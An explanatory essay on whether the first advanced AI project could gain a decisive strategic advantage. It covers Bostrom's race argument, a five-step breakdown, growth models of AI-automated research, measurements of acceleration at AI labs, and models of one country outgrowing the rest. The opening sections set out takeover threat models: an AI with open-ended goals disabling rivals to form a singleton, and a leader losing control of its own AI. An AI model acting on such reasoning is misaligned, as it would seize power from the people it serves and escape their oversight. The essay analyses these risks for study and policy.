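# Could the first advanced AI stop its rivals? Theory, history, measurements and surveys of machine-learning researchers

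## The claim and the steps it depends on

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He used it to ask whether the first project to build such a machine could stop every other project and keep its lead permanently. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces the idea to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and that the cycle could continue until people were far behind. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

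The argument has since reached governments. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in a widely read essay that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat the essay and the recommendation as part of a wider push to race, and question whether the winner would gain such power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also think it unclear that the advantage is possible, but they warn that a state that believed in it might go to war to stop a rival from gaining it.

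### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's fifth chapter describes a race between projects, each run by a company or a state. The leader is the project with the most capable AI, and the rest are followers. He thinks the number of winners depends mostly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish it before any follower begins. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, without any of them ever getting overwhelmingly ahead. He thinks either outcome is possible for anything in between.

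The argument compares the length of the transition with the leader's head start. Bostrom looked at six strategically important technologies of the Cold War and found that the runner-up arrived between one month and sixty months after the leader. A transition of a few weeks is shorter than almost any gap in that range. He granted that diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first owner to others by sale, copying, publication, hiring or theft, works against a leader. But a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is copying, and an AI that does its own research has no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

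In Bostrom's intermediate case, the transition takes a year and the leader enters it six months before the nearest follower. Each project's AI needs nine months to reach a crossover point, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the follower, which began in month six, doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen. For those three months, the leader has a strong superintelligence and the follower has an AI that still depends mainly on human engineers. Bostrom concluded that the leader could use that time to disable its competitors and form a singleton, even though the two transitions overlap for half a year.

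*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The advantage is thus a capacity that its holder might use, among other things, to form a singleton.

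The claim also requires that the holder of the lead would choose to stop its rivals. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s to do so, and Bostrom gave several reasons why people might hold back. People and states value each further unit of wealth or land less than the one before, so they refuse large gambles. Few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and no state would risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so an AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would take either at slightly better odds. Human organisations also follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the payoff, and they hesitate when they cannot foresee the outcome. They must also fear their own members. If sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of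 the sixty can later shut out the remaining twenty-five. An AI that acts as one agent has no such factions. Expense and loss of life also deter states, but Bostrom expected both to fall as the technological lead grew, and a state that could disarm all others without killing anyone would find a first strike far more tempting.

This last part of the argument assumes an AI with open-ended goals of its own. It applies much less to an AI that follows instructions from company managers or government ministers, because their caution and disagreements would affect the decision.

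### Lead time and capability gap

In Bostrom's example the leader is six months ahead from beginning to end, yet the six months are worth far more at the end. Two quantities are at work. Lead time is how long a follower takes to reach the capability the leader has now. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment. If capability doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable. With a doubling time of two years, a six-month lead is an edge of about 19 per cent. With a doubling time of one month it is a factor of 64. (Nobody has an agreed unit for capability, so the formula shows only how the two quantities relate.)

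Much disagreement about "being months ahead" is about how fast AI will be improving at the time, not about the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner, whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, held that a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage in AI, because the United States and China are probably only months apart.

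Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there may be no level of capability that gives a leader power over a rival just one level below, though advocates of racing seem to assume there is. A leader at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, reaching a level first is worth little unless the leader also widens the lead.

### Five steps

The claim that the first project could stop its rivals for good joins five separate claims:

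1. One project is ahead when the critical capability arrives, meaning the point at which AI can drive its own improvement.
2. Its capability gap over the followers holds or grows.
3. The gap converts into power to stop the others.
4. The leader chooses to use that power.
5. The result lasts.

The claim requires a single project to be ahead, and that condition can fail even if AI becomes enormously capable. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace observed that the copies of an AI might together outproduce the rest of humanity while different parties across society controlled them. She called such divided control the usual outcome for new technologies. Rivals might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before it gains the advantage. Or the leader might lose control of its own AI, in which case the AI might hold the advantage but no company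 or state would.

Whether the leader keeps its lead depends on how quickly its technology spreads to rivals and on how hard further progress is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that AI companies could not keep a determined state from stealing a model's trained parameters. Bostrom thought a rival would need months to switch to the leader's approach even if it could watch closely, but a reader in Grace's discussion group asked why someone with the leader's code could not simply run it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could instead grow rapidly once one group automates AI research. That depends on the returns to research effort, which determine whether progress from automated research speeds up or slows down.

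The size of the leading project also matters. In the same 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Another participant replied that a project need not outproduce everyone if it can overpower the armies or steal efficiently. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a rich firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated than to plunder others. A later AI Impacts essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts that the winner would need more innovative power than everyone else combined and argues that a superintelligence would have it after an intelligence explosion. Christiano's estimate is a stronger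 objection to a small team winning in a gradual transition than to a win by a large state, or by a leader whose AI improves a thousandfold while its rivals' AI stands still.

Whether the leader can turn a gap into power depends on what rivals can still do in return. Patell and Guest note that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating rivals may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. In a 2025 analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz recalls that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being stronger by every measure. The leader also needs time. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022),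 argues that a rival may find a defence before the leader has finished, because resisting requires less than dominating.

A leader with the power to stop others may still decline to use it, for the reasons Bostrom listed, and definitions of a decisive strategic advantage differ on whether the holder must be willing to use it. Bostrom's definition, "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", includes no condition about will or duration. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has the "plausible political will" to use it, but does not require world domination. The holder need only keep everyone else from developing stronger technology while its own development continues. Patell and Guest instead require the advantage to last, so one that rivals could later erode would not qualify. An author who calls a decisive strategic advantage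 unlikely may therefore doubt that a leader would have enough power, that it would use that power, or that the advantage would last.

A leader's advantage can fail to be permanent if followers catch up later or find strength elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises American arguments for racing because they assume that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent strategic position. Bostrom in effect replies that a leader need not stay ahead of its rivals forever if it can stop them once. In his 2005 note, he suggested that surveillance and other security technologies might then keep a singleton stable indefinitely.

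### Three comparisons

Evidence about these steps is easy to misread, because "how far ahead will AI be?" can refer to at least three comparisons: an AI with an unaided human, an AI with humans who use AI tools, or one project's AI with another's. The surveys of machine-learning researchers were about how far AI would surpass humans, but the five steps concern the gap between projects. If every project had an AI a thousand times as productive as a person, no project would have a capability lead over the others.

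A chess match cited in Grace's discussion group mixes the effect of human help with the difference between two programs. The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program rated about 3050, lost by 3.5 to 0.5 to Stockfish 5, the best program of 2014, rated 3290. The commenter offered this as evidence that a human partner has less and less to add. But under the standard rating formula, Stockfish 5 would be expected to score about 3.2 points out of 4 against the older program alone. The difference between the programs therefore accounts for most of the result, and four games are too few to show what Naroditsky contributed. A fairer test of human help would have given him Stockfish 5 as well.

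Rival projects that use AI tools can likewise keep pace with the leader's AI only if their tools are nearly as good. This depends on whether the leader sells its best model or keeps it for internal deployment (use only inside the company).

### What happens when the steps multiply

Even if each of the five steps is fairly likely, it can be unlikely that all five happen. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Each is the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have happened.

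| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| One project is ahead | 80% | 80% |
| Its gap holds or grows | 70% | 56% |
| The gap converts into power to stop others | 70% | 39% |
| The leader uses that power | 70% | 27% |
| The result lasts | 80% | 22% |

Adding ten percentage points to every step raises the total to 41 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 11. Someone whose estimate for each step is slightly too low will therefore get a total that is far too low, and the error grows with the number of steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive and put his chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 per cent, though Trump went on to win it. In a passage quoted in *Multiple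 Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky says that a forecaster must picture a world in which every earlier stage has gone through, and that people who try this rarely change their estimates enough.

Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities gives the wrong answer here because the steps share causes. Suppose AI is equally likely to improve very fast or slowly, and each of the five steps has a probability of 90 per cent if it improves very fast and 50 per cent if it improves slowly. Each step taken alone then has a probability of 70 per cent, and multiplying five of those gives 17 per cent. The correct answer is 31 per cent, because each step that succeeds makes it more likely that AI is improving fast. By the fifth step, the conditional probability has risen from 70 to 87 per cent. Dependence can also make the combined probability lower than the product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an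 intelligence explosion, which would widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, also raises the risk that the leader loses control of its AI.

A chain of this kind also covers only one route to a singleton. A follower might overtake the leader and then dominate, or states might create a singleton by treaty, so a forecast of whether any singleton will form would have to add in the probabilities of such routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses how adding many loosely estimated routes can inflate the total, just as multiplying many loosely estimated steps can shrink it.

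## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

If AI starts to improve faster, a leader's capability gap can grow even while its lead time stays the same. The usual reason to expect faster improvement is that AI will take over the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by academics and staff of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out the current form of this argument. It concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind an AI, because a company can use a software improvement in its own research almost at once. Better chips take longer because factories have to produce them.

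In their mechanism, AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The first step alone could be very large. OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and AI systems on one research benchmark used about 500,000 tokens for a task of up to eight hours. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about tenfold either way. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert will cost no more to run than today's systems. The size of the workforce also depends on chips as much as on the model, so a follower with similar data centres would have a similar workforce once its own AI reached expert level.

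### The growth equation

To work out whether the loop speeds up or dies away, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- *A* is software quality, for instance how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises.
- *E* is research labour, human or automated.
- λ (lambda) is the effect of adding researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work.
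- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

Once AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Putting *A* in place of *E* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, where *c* is a constant:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

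The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the software keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each year. If *r* equals 1, the extra labour offsets the growing difficulty and the growth rate stays constant. If *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the model, *A* then reaches infinity in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality, and Chan and colleagues point out that *r* must eventually drop below 1 because computation has physical limits.

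The estimates of *r* come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In it, Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research labour and compared its growth with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Software is then improving more than ten times as fast as today, and makes a year's progress at the present pace in about five weeks.

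That result depends on *r* staying constant for a year and a half. *r* is the ratio of λ to β, but the timing also depends on the difference between them. In the original economic model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

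A tenfold speed-up in software progress would also speed up AI progress by less than tenfold. In its simulations, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional computing. On that split, a tenfold speed-up in software progress would make AI improve about five and a half times as fast, if computing kept growing as before.

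### How much of the research AI already does

The calculation starts from full automation, which no company has reached, though the share of work done by AI is rising quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Extrapolating from this trend, they tentatively expect AI to handle research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

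OpenAI published similar measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. But among the tasks the agents completed that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the agents' output.

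Such figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. The best evidence on progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty.

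Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but a large gap between the two figures is expected anyway, because a faster programmer still has to wait for experiments to finish. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall progress doubles when each person works about five times as fast.

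METR's estimate of a doubling also depends on which models are compared. It falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A faster pace can have causes other than the feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can raise the pace once without making the next advance come sooner.

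### What could slow the loop

*r* already includes diminishing returns, but they are hard to measure. For language models, Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent range for *r* is about 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields extend below 1, in one case to 0.4. Counting papers also misses ideas from neighbouring fields, and language models have borrowed many from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing since late 2022. By their figures, research inputs grew at a weighted rate of about 1.15 a year in natural logarithms and software efficiency at about 1.1, or threefold a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year, as a later published estimate suggests, *r* is about 1.6, which is above the threshold.

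Chan and colleagues say the estimates could be biased in either direction. Computing also grew rapidly in the years the data cover, and some software advances help only in very large models, so the estimates may attribute to software some gains that required more chips. But most estimates omit improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace an exceptional one.

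Compute, the supply of chips for running experiments, could be a more serious obstacle. Ho and Whitfill give it a weight of roughly two-thirds in AI research. If compute stays fixed while automated labour multiplies, a simple version of their model leaves only a third of the original returns. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to 0.4 to 0.6, too low to sustain the loop. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a different formula, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit still allows a tenfold speed-up, so a bottleneck could prevent runaway growth but still let a leader move very fast for a while.

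Which formula is more accurate depends on how researchers test ideas. An explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and more plausible if small experiments can predict what will work at full scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want more data. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in the conclusion. If compute is the main constraint, the advantage will go to the project with the most chips, which may not be the one with the best model.

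Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around this shortage by training models on their own successful attempts. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less because experiments are often slow and expensive. A leader could therefore pull far ahead in software research but gain a much smaller lead in fields that depend on laboratories.

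Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the cost of running automated researchers from the share of research tasks they can perform. Each has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines how fast progress accelerates in the long run. For example, millions of cheap automated programmers would add little if people still had to choose every experiment.

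In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Doubling that fast would require each new model to be several times as efficient as the last, or developers to improve models without retraining them, which they already do to some extent. Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time. He shows that if this time cannot fall below some minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but only because each step is larger than the one before. Unlike in the simple equation, its speed never becomes infinite. In a race with three-month generations, a follower three months behind is one model behind, and the leader's advantage is whatever that model adds.

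### From lead time to capability gap

Converting a lead in months into a gap in software efficiency requires a rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates one by placing 179 models on a single scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. Its central estimate is that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level sixfold each year. At that rate, a three-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's (6^0.25). If AI-driven research made progress ten times faster, the same three months would contain two and a half years of progress, and the leader's software would be about 90 times as efficient (6^2.5).

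The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with estimates from different families of models ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year. At high speed, this uncertainty matters enormously:

| Yearly gain in efficiency at today's pace | Gap from a three-month lead today | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 16 times |
| 6 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 88 times |
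| 50 times | 2.7 times | 7 times | about 18,000 times |

The last column assumes that progress has already been ten times as fast for the whole three months, but on the path that Chan and colleagues calculated, the pace builds up gradually. If a follower repeats every step three months after the leader, the gap between them is a factor of about 1.6 at the start, 2.5 after a year and 14 in the seventeenth month. The leader would therefore have to keep its three-month lead for more than a year, despite losing ideas to its rival through hiring, publication and theft, before that lead was worth much more than it is today.

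### When the leader reaches a ceiling

A gap that grows in this way closes again if the leader runs out of improvements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) projects a further thousandfold gain in training efficiency within about a decade. If, for illustration, that were all the gain that remained, a leader on the same path would reach the ceiling just before the end of month 18, when its software would be about 22 times as efficient as the follower's. The follower would reach the ceiling three months later, closing the gap. At today's pace, the follower would need about 21 months to make that 22-fold gain.

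The leader therefore has to act while the follower is still improving. In this example it has three months, as in Bostrom's, but here the follower is catching up throughout. A higher ceiling would make the largest gap larger, but once the leader stopped improving, it would still have no more than its original lead time. It would have longer only if the follower's own research failed to speed up.

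Even a 90-fold gap in efficiency is hard to translate into power over a rival. The leader can train an AI of a given level with a ninetieth of the computing or, very roughly, run 90 times as many copies on the same chips. A rival can make up for worse software with more chips, which is easy for a gap of 1.6 and close to impossible for one of 90. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with computing held fixed, better algorithms add about 0.3 points a year on their benchmark scale, so two and a half years of such progress come to about 0.74 points. On the same scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) is 0.88 points above its GPT-4o (2024). A company with GPT-5 would have had much better tools than one with GPT-4o, but hardly the means to disarm it. The same gap might matter more between more capable AIs, for example if one could break into a rival's defended networks and the other could not.

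Ord objects that the standard equation does not describe an intelligence explosion. If *A* is efficiency, the model describes a growing supply of labour of constant quality. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, because an AI could also do research that made it more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, a barely coherent model from 2019, would arguably change little. Nobody knows how to convert greater intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers, so the models are weakest at representing intelligence, which would matter most in a contest between projects. Chan and colleagues add that even a superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because new technologies also need physical experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval.

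### Conditions, and a missing rival

Growth models can be used to work out whether progress accelerates, how soon and for how long, but the values of λ and β, the weight of compute and the length of a training run have to be measured. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier estimates of the returns to software research and judged runaway growth plausible, though the evidence was not conclusive. Ho and Whitfill think that little more can be learned from existing data and propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovered. Another would test whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones, though only a few companies could afford the largest runs.

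Better measurements of *r* would not settle whether a leader stays alone, because the equation contains only one project. The follower in the examples above is a copy of the leader that starts later, learns nothing from the leader and has no setbacks that the leader didn't have. Ord expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. That follows if each project's discoveries stay secret. If the follower obtains the leader's methods, its software quality jumps towards the leader's and most of the gap disappears, however large *r* is.

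Anthropic acts as though its methods could spread to other developers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The worry makes sense only if others could use the information, and it gives a company whose research is accelerating a strong reason to become more secretive.

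## Models of one country outgrowing the rest

A leader that kept its methods secret might not need to disarm its rivals, because its economy could grow until every other economy was too small to compete. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He sets aside whether rivals would use force to stop it, and calls his conclusions tentative. The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent, since the countries that industrialised pulled far ahead of the rest. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), President Trump's economic advisers asked whether AI would cause a second such divergence.

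### How faster growth widens a lead

When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size stays the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 3 per cent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he assumes would automate physical as well as mental work. A country could then turn its output into more labour by building chips and robots, and the extra labour would produce more output. The larger the economy became, the faster it would grow. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

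His illustration uses an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. Suppose economy A starts at 150 and economy B at 100, with a value of *k* at which A initially grows by 3 per cent a year and B by 2 per cent.

| Year | A (growth rate) | B (growth rate) | A as a multiple of B |
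|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 (3%) | 100 (2%) | 1.5 |
| 20 | 375 (7.5%) | 167 (3.3%) | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1,500 (30%) | 250 (5%) | 6 |
| 33 | 15,000 (300%) | 294 (5.9%) | 51 |

B follows the same path as A, always just under 17 years behind, but A grows from one and a half times B's size to 51 times. The equation gives infinite output soon after year 33, so the last row is not a forecast.

A leading country can outgrow the rest without infinite growth if its output doubles in much less time than the length of its lead. At today's growth of about 3 per cent, an economy 50 per cent larger than another is about 14 years ahead. Davidson calculates that if output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as the other country and produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output. He thinks economies near the limits of technology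 could double in weeks.

### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

The two economies in the table do not trade with each other or with anyone else. If countries trade, the growth rate depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output.

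Davidson thinks the country leading in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of the total. The same change would give China two-thirds. Britain's rise shows that a country's share can multiply, but it took four centuries and stopped at 8 per cent, so it doesn't show that one country can pass half. Davidson's other candidate is the United States with its allies, which he puts above half already. The shares he lists for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, so losing any one of them would take the group below half.

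A bloc might also hesitate because its members fear that some of them would later outgrow the others. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

No country can yet make everything that growth requires. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on factories run by Taiwan's TSMC. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would regain its earlier output in about 19 months. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms. His example assumes that both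 sides lose equally, which would be wrong if the leader depended on a foreign machine that it could not replace.

### Claiming resources in space

Davidson's second argument is that a country could outgrow the rest by seizing resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the solar system's energy could have a far larger economy than any confined to the planet. If a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize more than 90 per cent of these resources, its moderate lead would become overwhelming. Davidson does not know whether the first country to reach them could take so much.

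Even if each country claimed a share of the solar system no larger than its share of world output, the claims could make a temporary lead permanent. Followers would still match the leader's technology once it reached a ceiling, as in the software race. But a leader that had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system while it produced 90 per cent of world output would still hold far more resources than its rivals after they caught up. The lead would last only if other countries respected the claims or could not contest them, and Davidson excluded military power from his analysis.

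### Copying by followers

Followers can also catch up much earlier by copying the leader's inventions, an objection Davidson finds fairly convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, an earlier reasoning model, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing used per answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A follower can also train its AI on the output of a model it pays to use, or take a robot apart to copy its design.

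To prevent this, a government would have to forbid profitable sales. When an American firm sells a technology to a German one, both gain, but German industry also learns something about how to make it. The American firm has no reason to take that into account. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI to direct German workers in German factories as they build new kinds of robots. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. The US government could ban such deals, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

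Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that an American-led bloc extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. In the other case he describes, a small group seizes power with the help of obedient AI and then blocks the trades that spread technology.

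Copying could shorten the 14-year lead in his calculation to months. The calculation assumes that growth depends on an economy's size, so a follower grows as fast as the leader did only after reaching the same size. But growth might depend mainly on technology. If a follower obtained the leader's AI and robot designs after six months, its boom might start only six months late. If each economy doubled every year once its boom began, that delay would increase the leader's size relative to the follower's only 1.4-fold. As with capability, the same delay would matter far more if they doubled every month.

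### Whether copying speeds up too

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged Davidson on this point in a 2025 discussion. He had claimed in his 2019 essay for AI Impacts that leaks and spying would not speed up along with research. In the discussion, he argued that if the leader's AI made progress 100 times as fast as today, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Like Bostrom, he expected a workforce of AIs to leak fewer secrets, and he thought that better AI would make the leader harder to hack.

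Davidson asked why invention would speed up more than copying. Someone who copies starts with clues, such as the finished product or a published graph, and a follower with its own AI could use it to study them. He also thought that spies and hackers accounted for only a small part of diffusion and sales and publications mattered more.

Kokotajlo and Davidson had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo imagined a leader with superintelligent AI and rivals without it. He agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil had superintelligent workforces of their own, copying might become almost 100 times faster. Davidson imagined a Europe that used Chinese AI a few months behind the leader's, or bought the leader's AI. Kokotajlo answered that six months was a huge gap during an intelligence explosion, so a follower would copy faster than unaided humans could, but much more slowly than the leader invented.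 Davidson largely accepted this. He estimated that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be worth having a thousand times as many researchers, who would also be much smarter and think four times as fast. He then found it quite plausible that Germany, using Chinese AI, could not copy quickly enough.

A formula in a later model makes the disagreement precise. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a leader whose capability rises by *v* a month and a follower whose own research adds *a* a month. Copying closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If all three stay constant, the gap settles at:

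G = (v − a) / δ

If research becomes 100 times as fast in both countries, the gap between them depends on how much copying speeds up. If copying stays as slow as before, the gap becomes 100 times as large, as Kokotajlo expected. If copying also becomes 100 times as fast, the gap does not change, which is close to Davidson's original view.

A lagging country's access to the leader's AI could matter more than the quality of its own AI. Davidson thought that if several American companies had equally good AI, competition would probably lead one of them to sell it to German firms, which could then use it to copy American products. A single project that had made the inventions itself would have good reason to refuse to sell. How far a country can pull ahead therefore depends partly on how many leading projects it has.

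### A race to build factories

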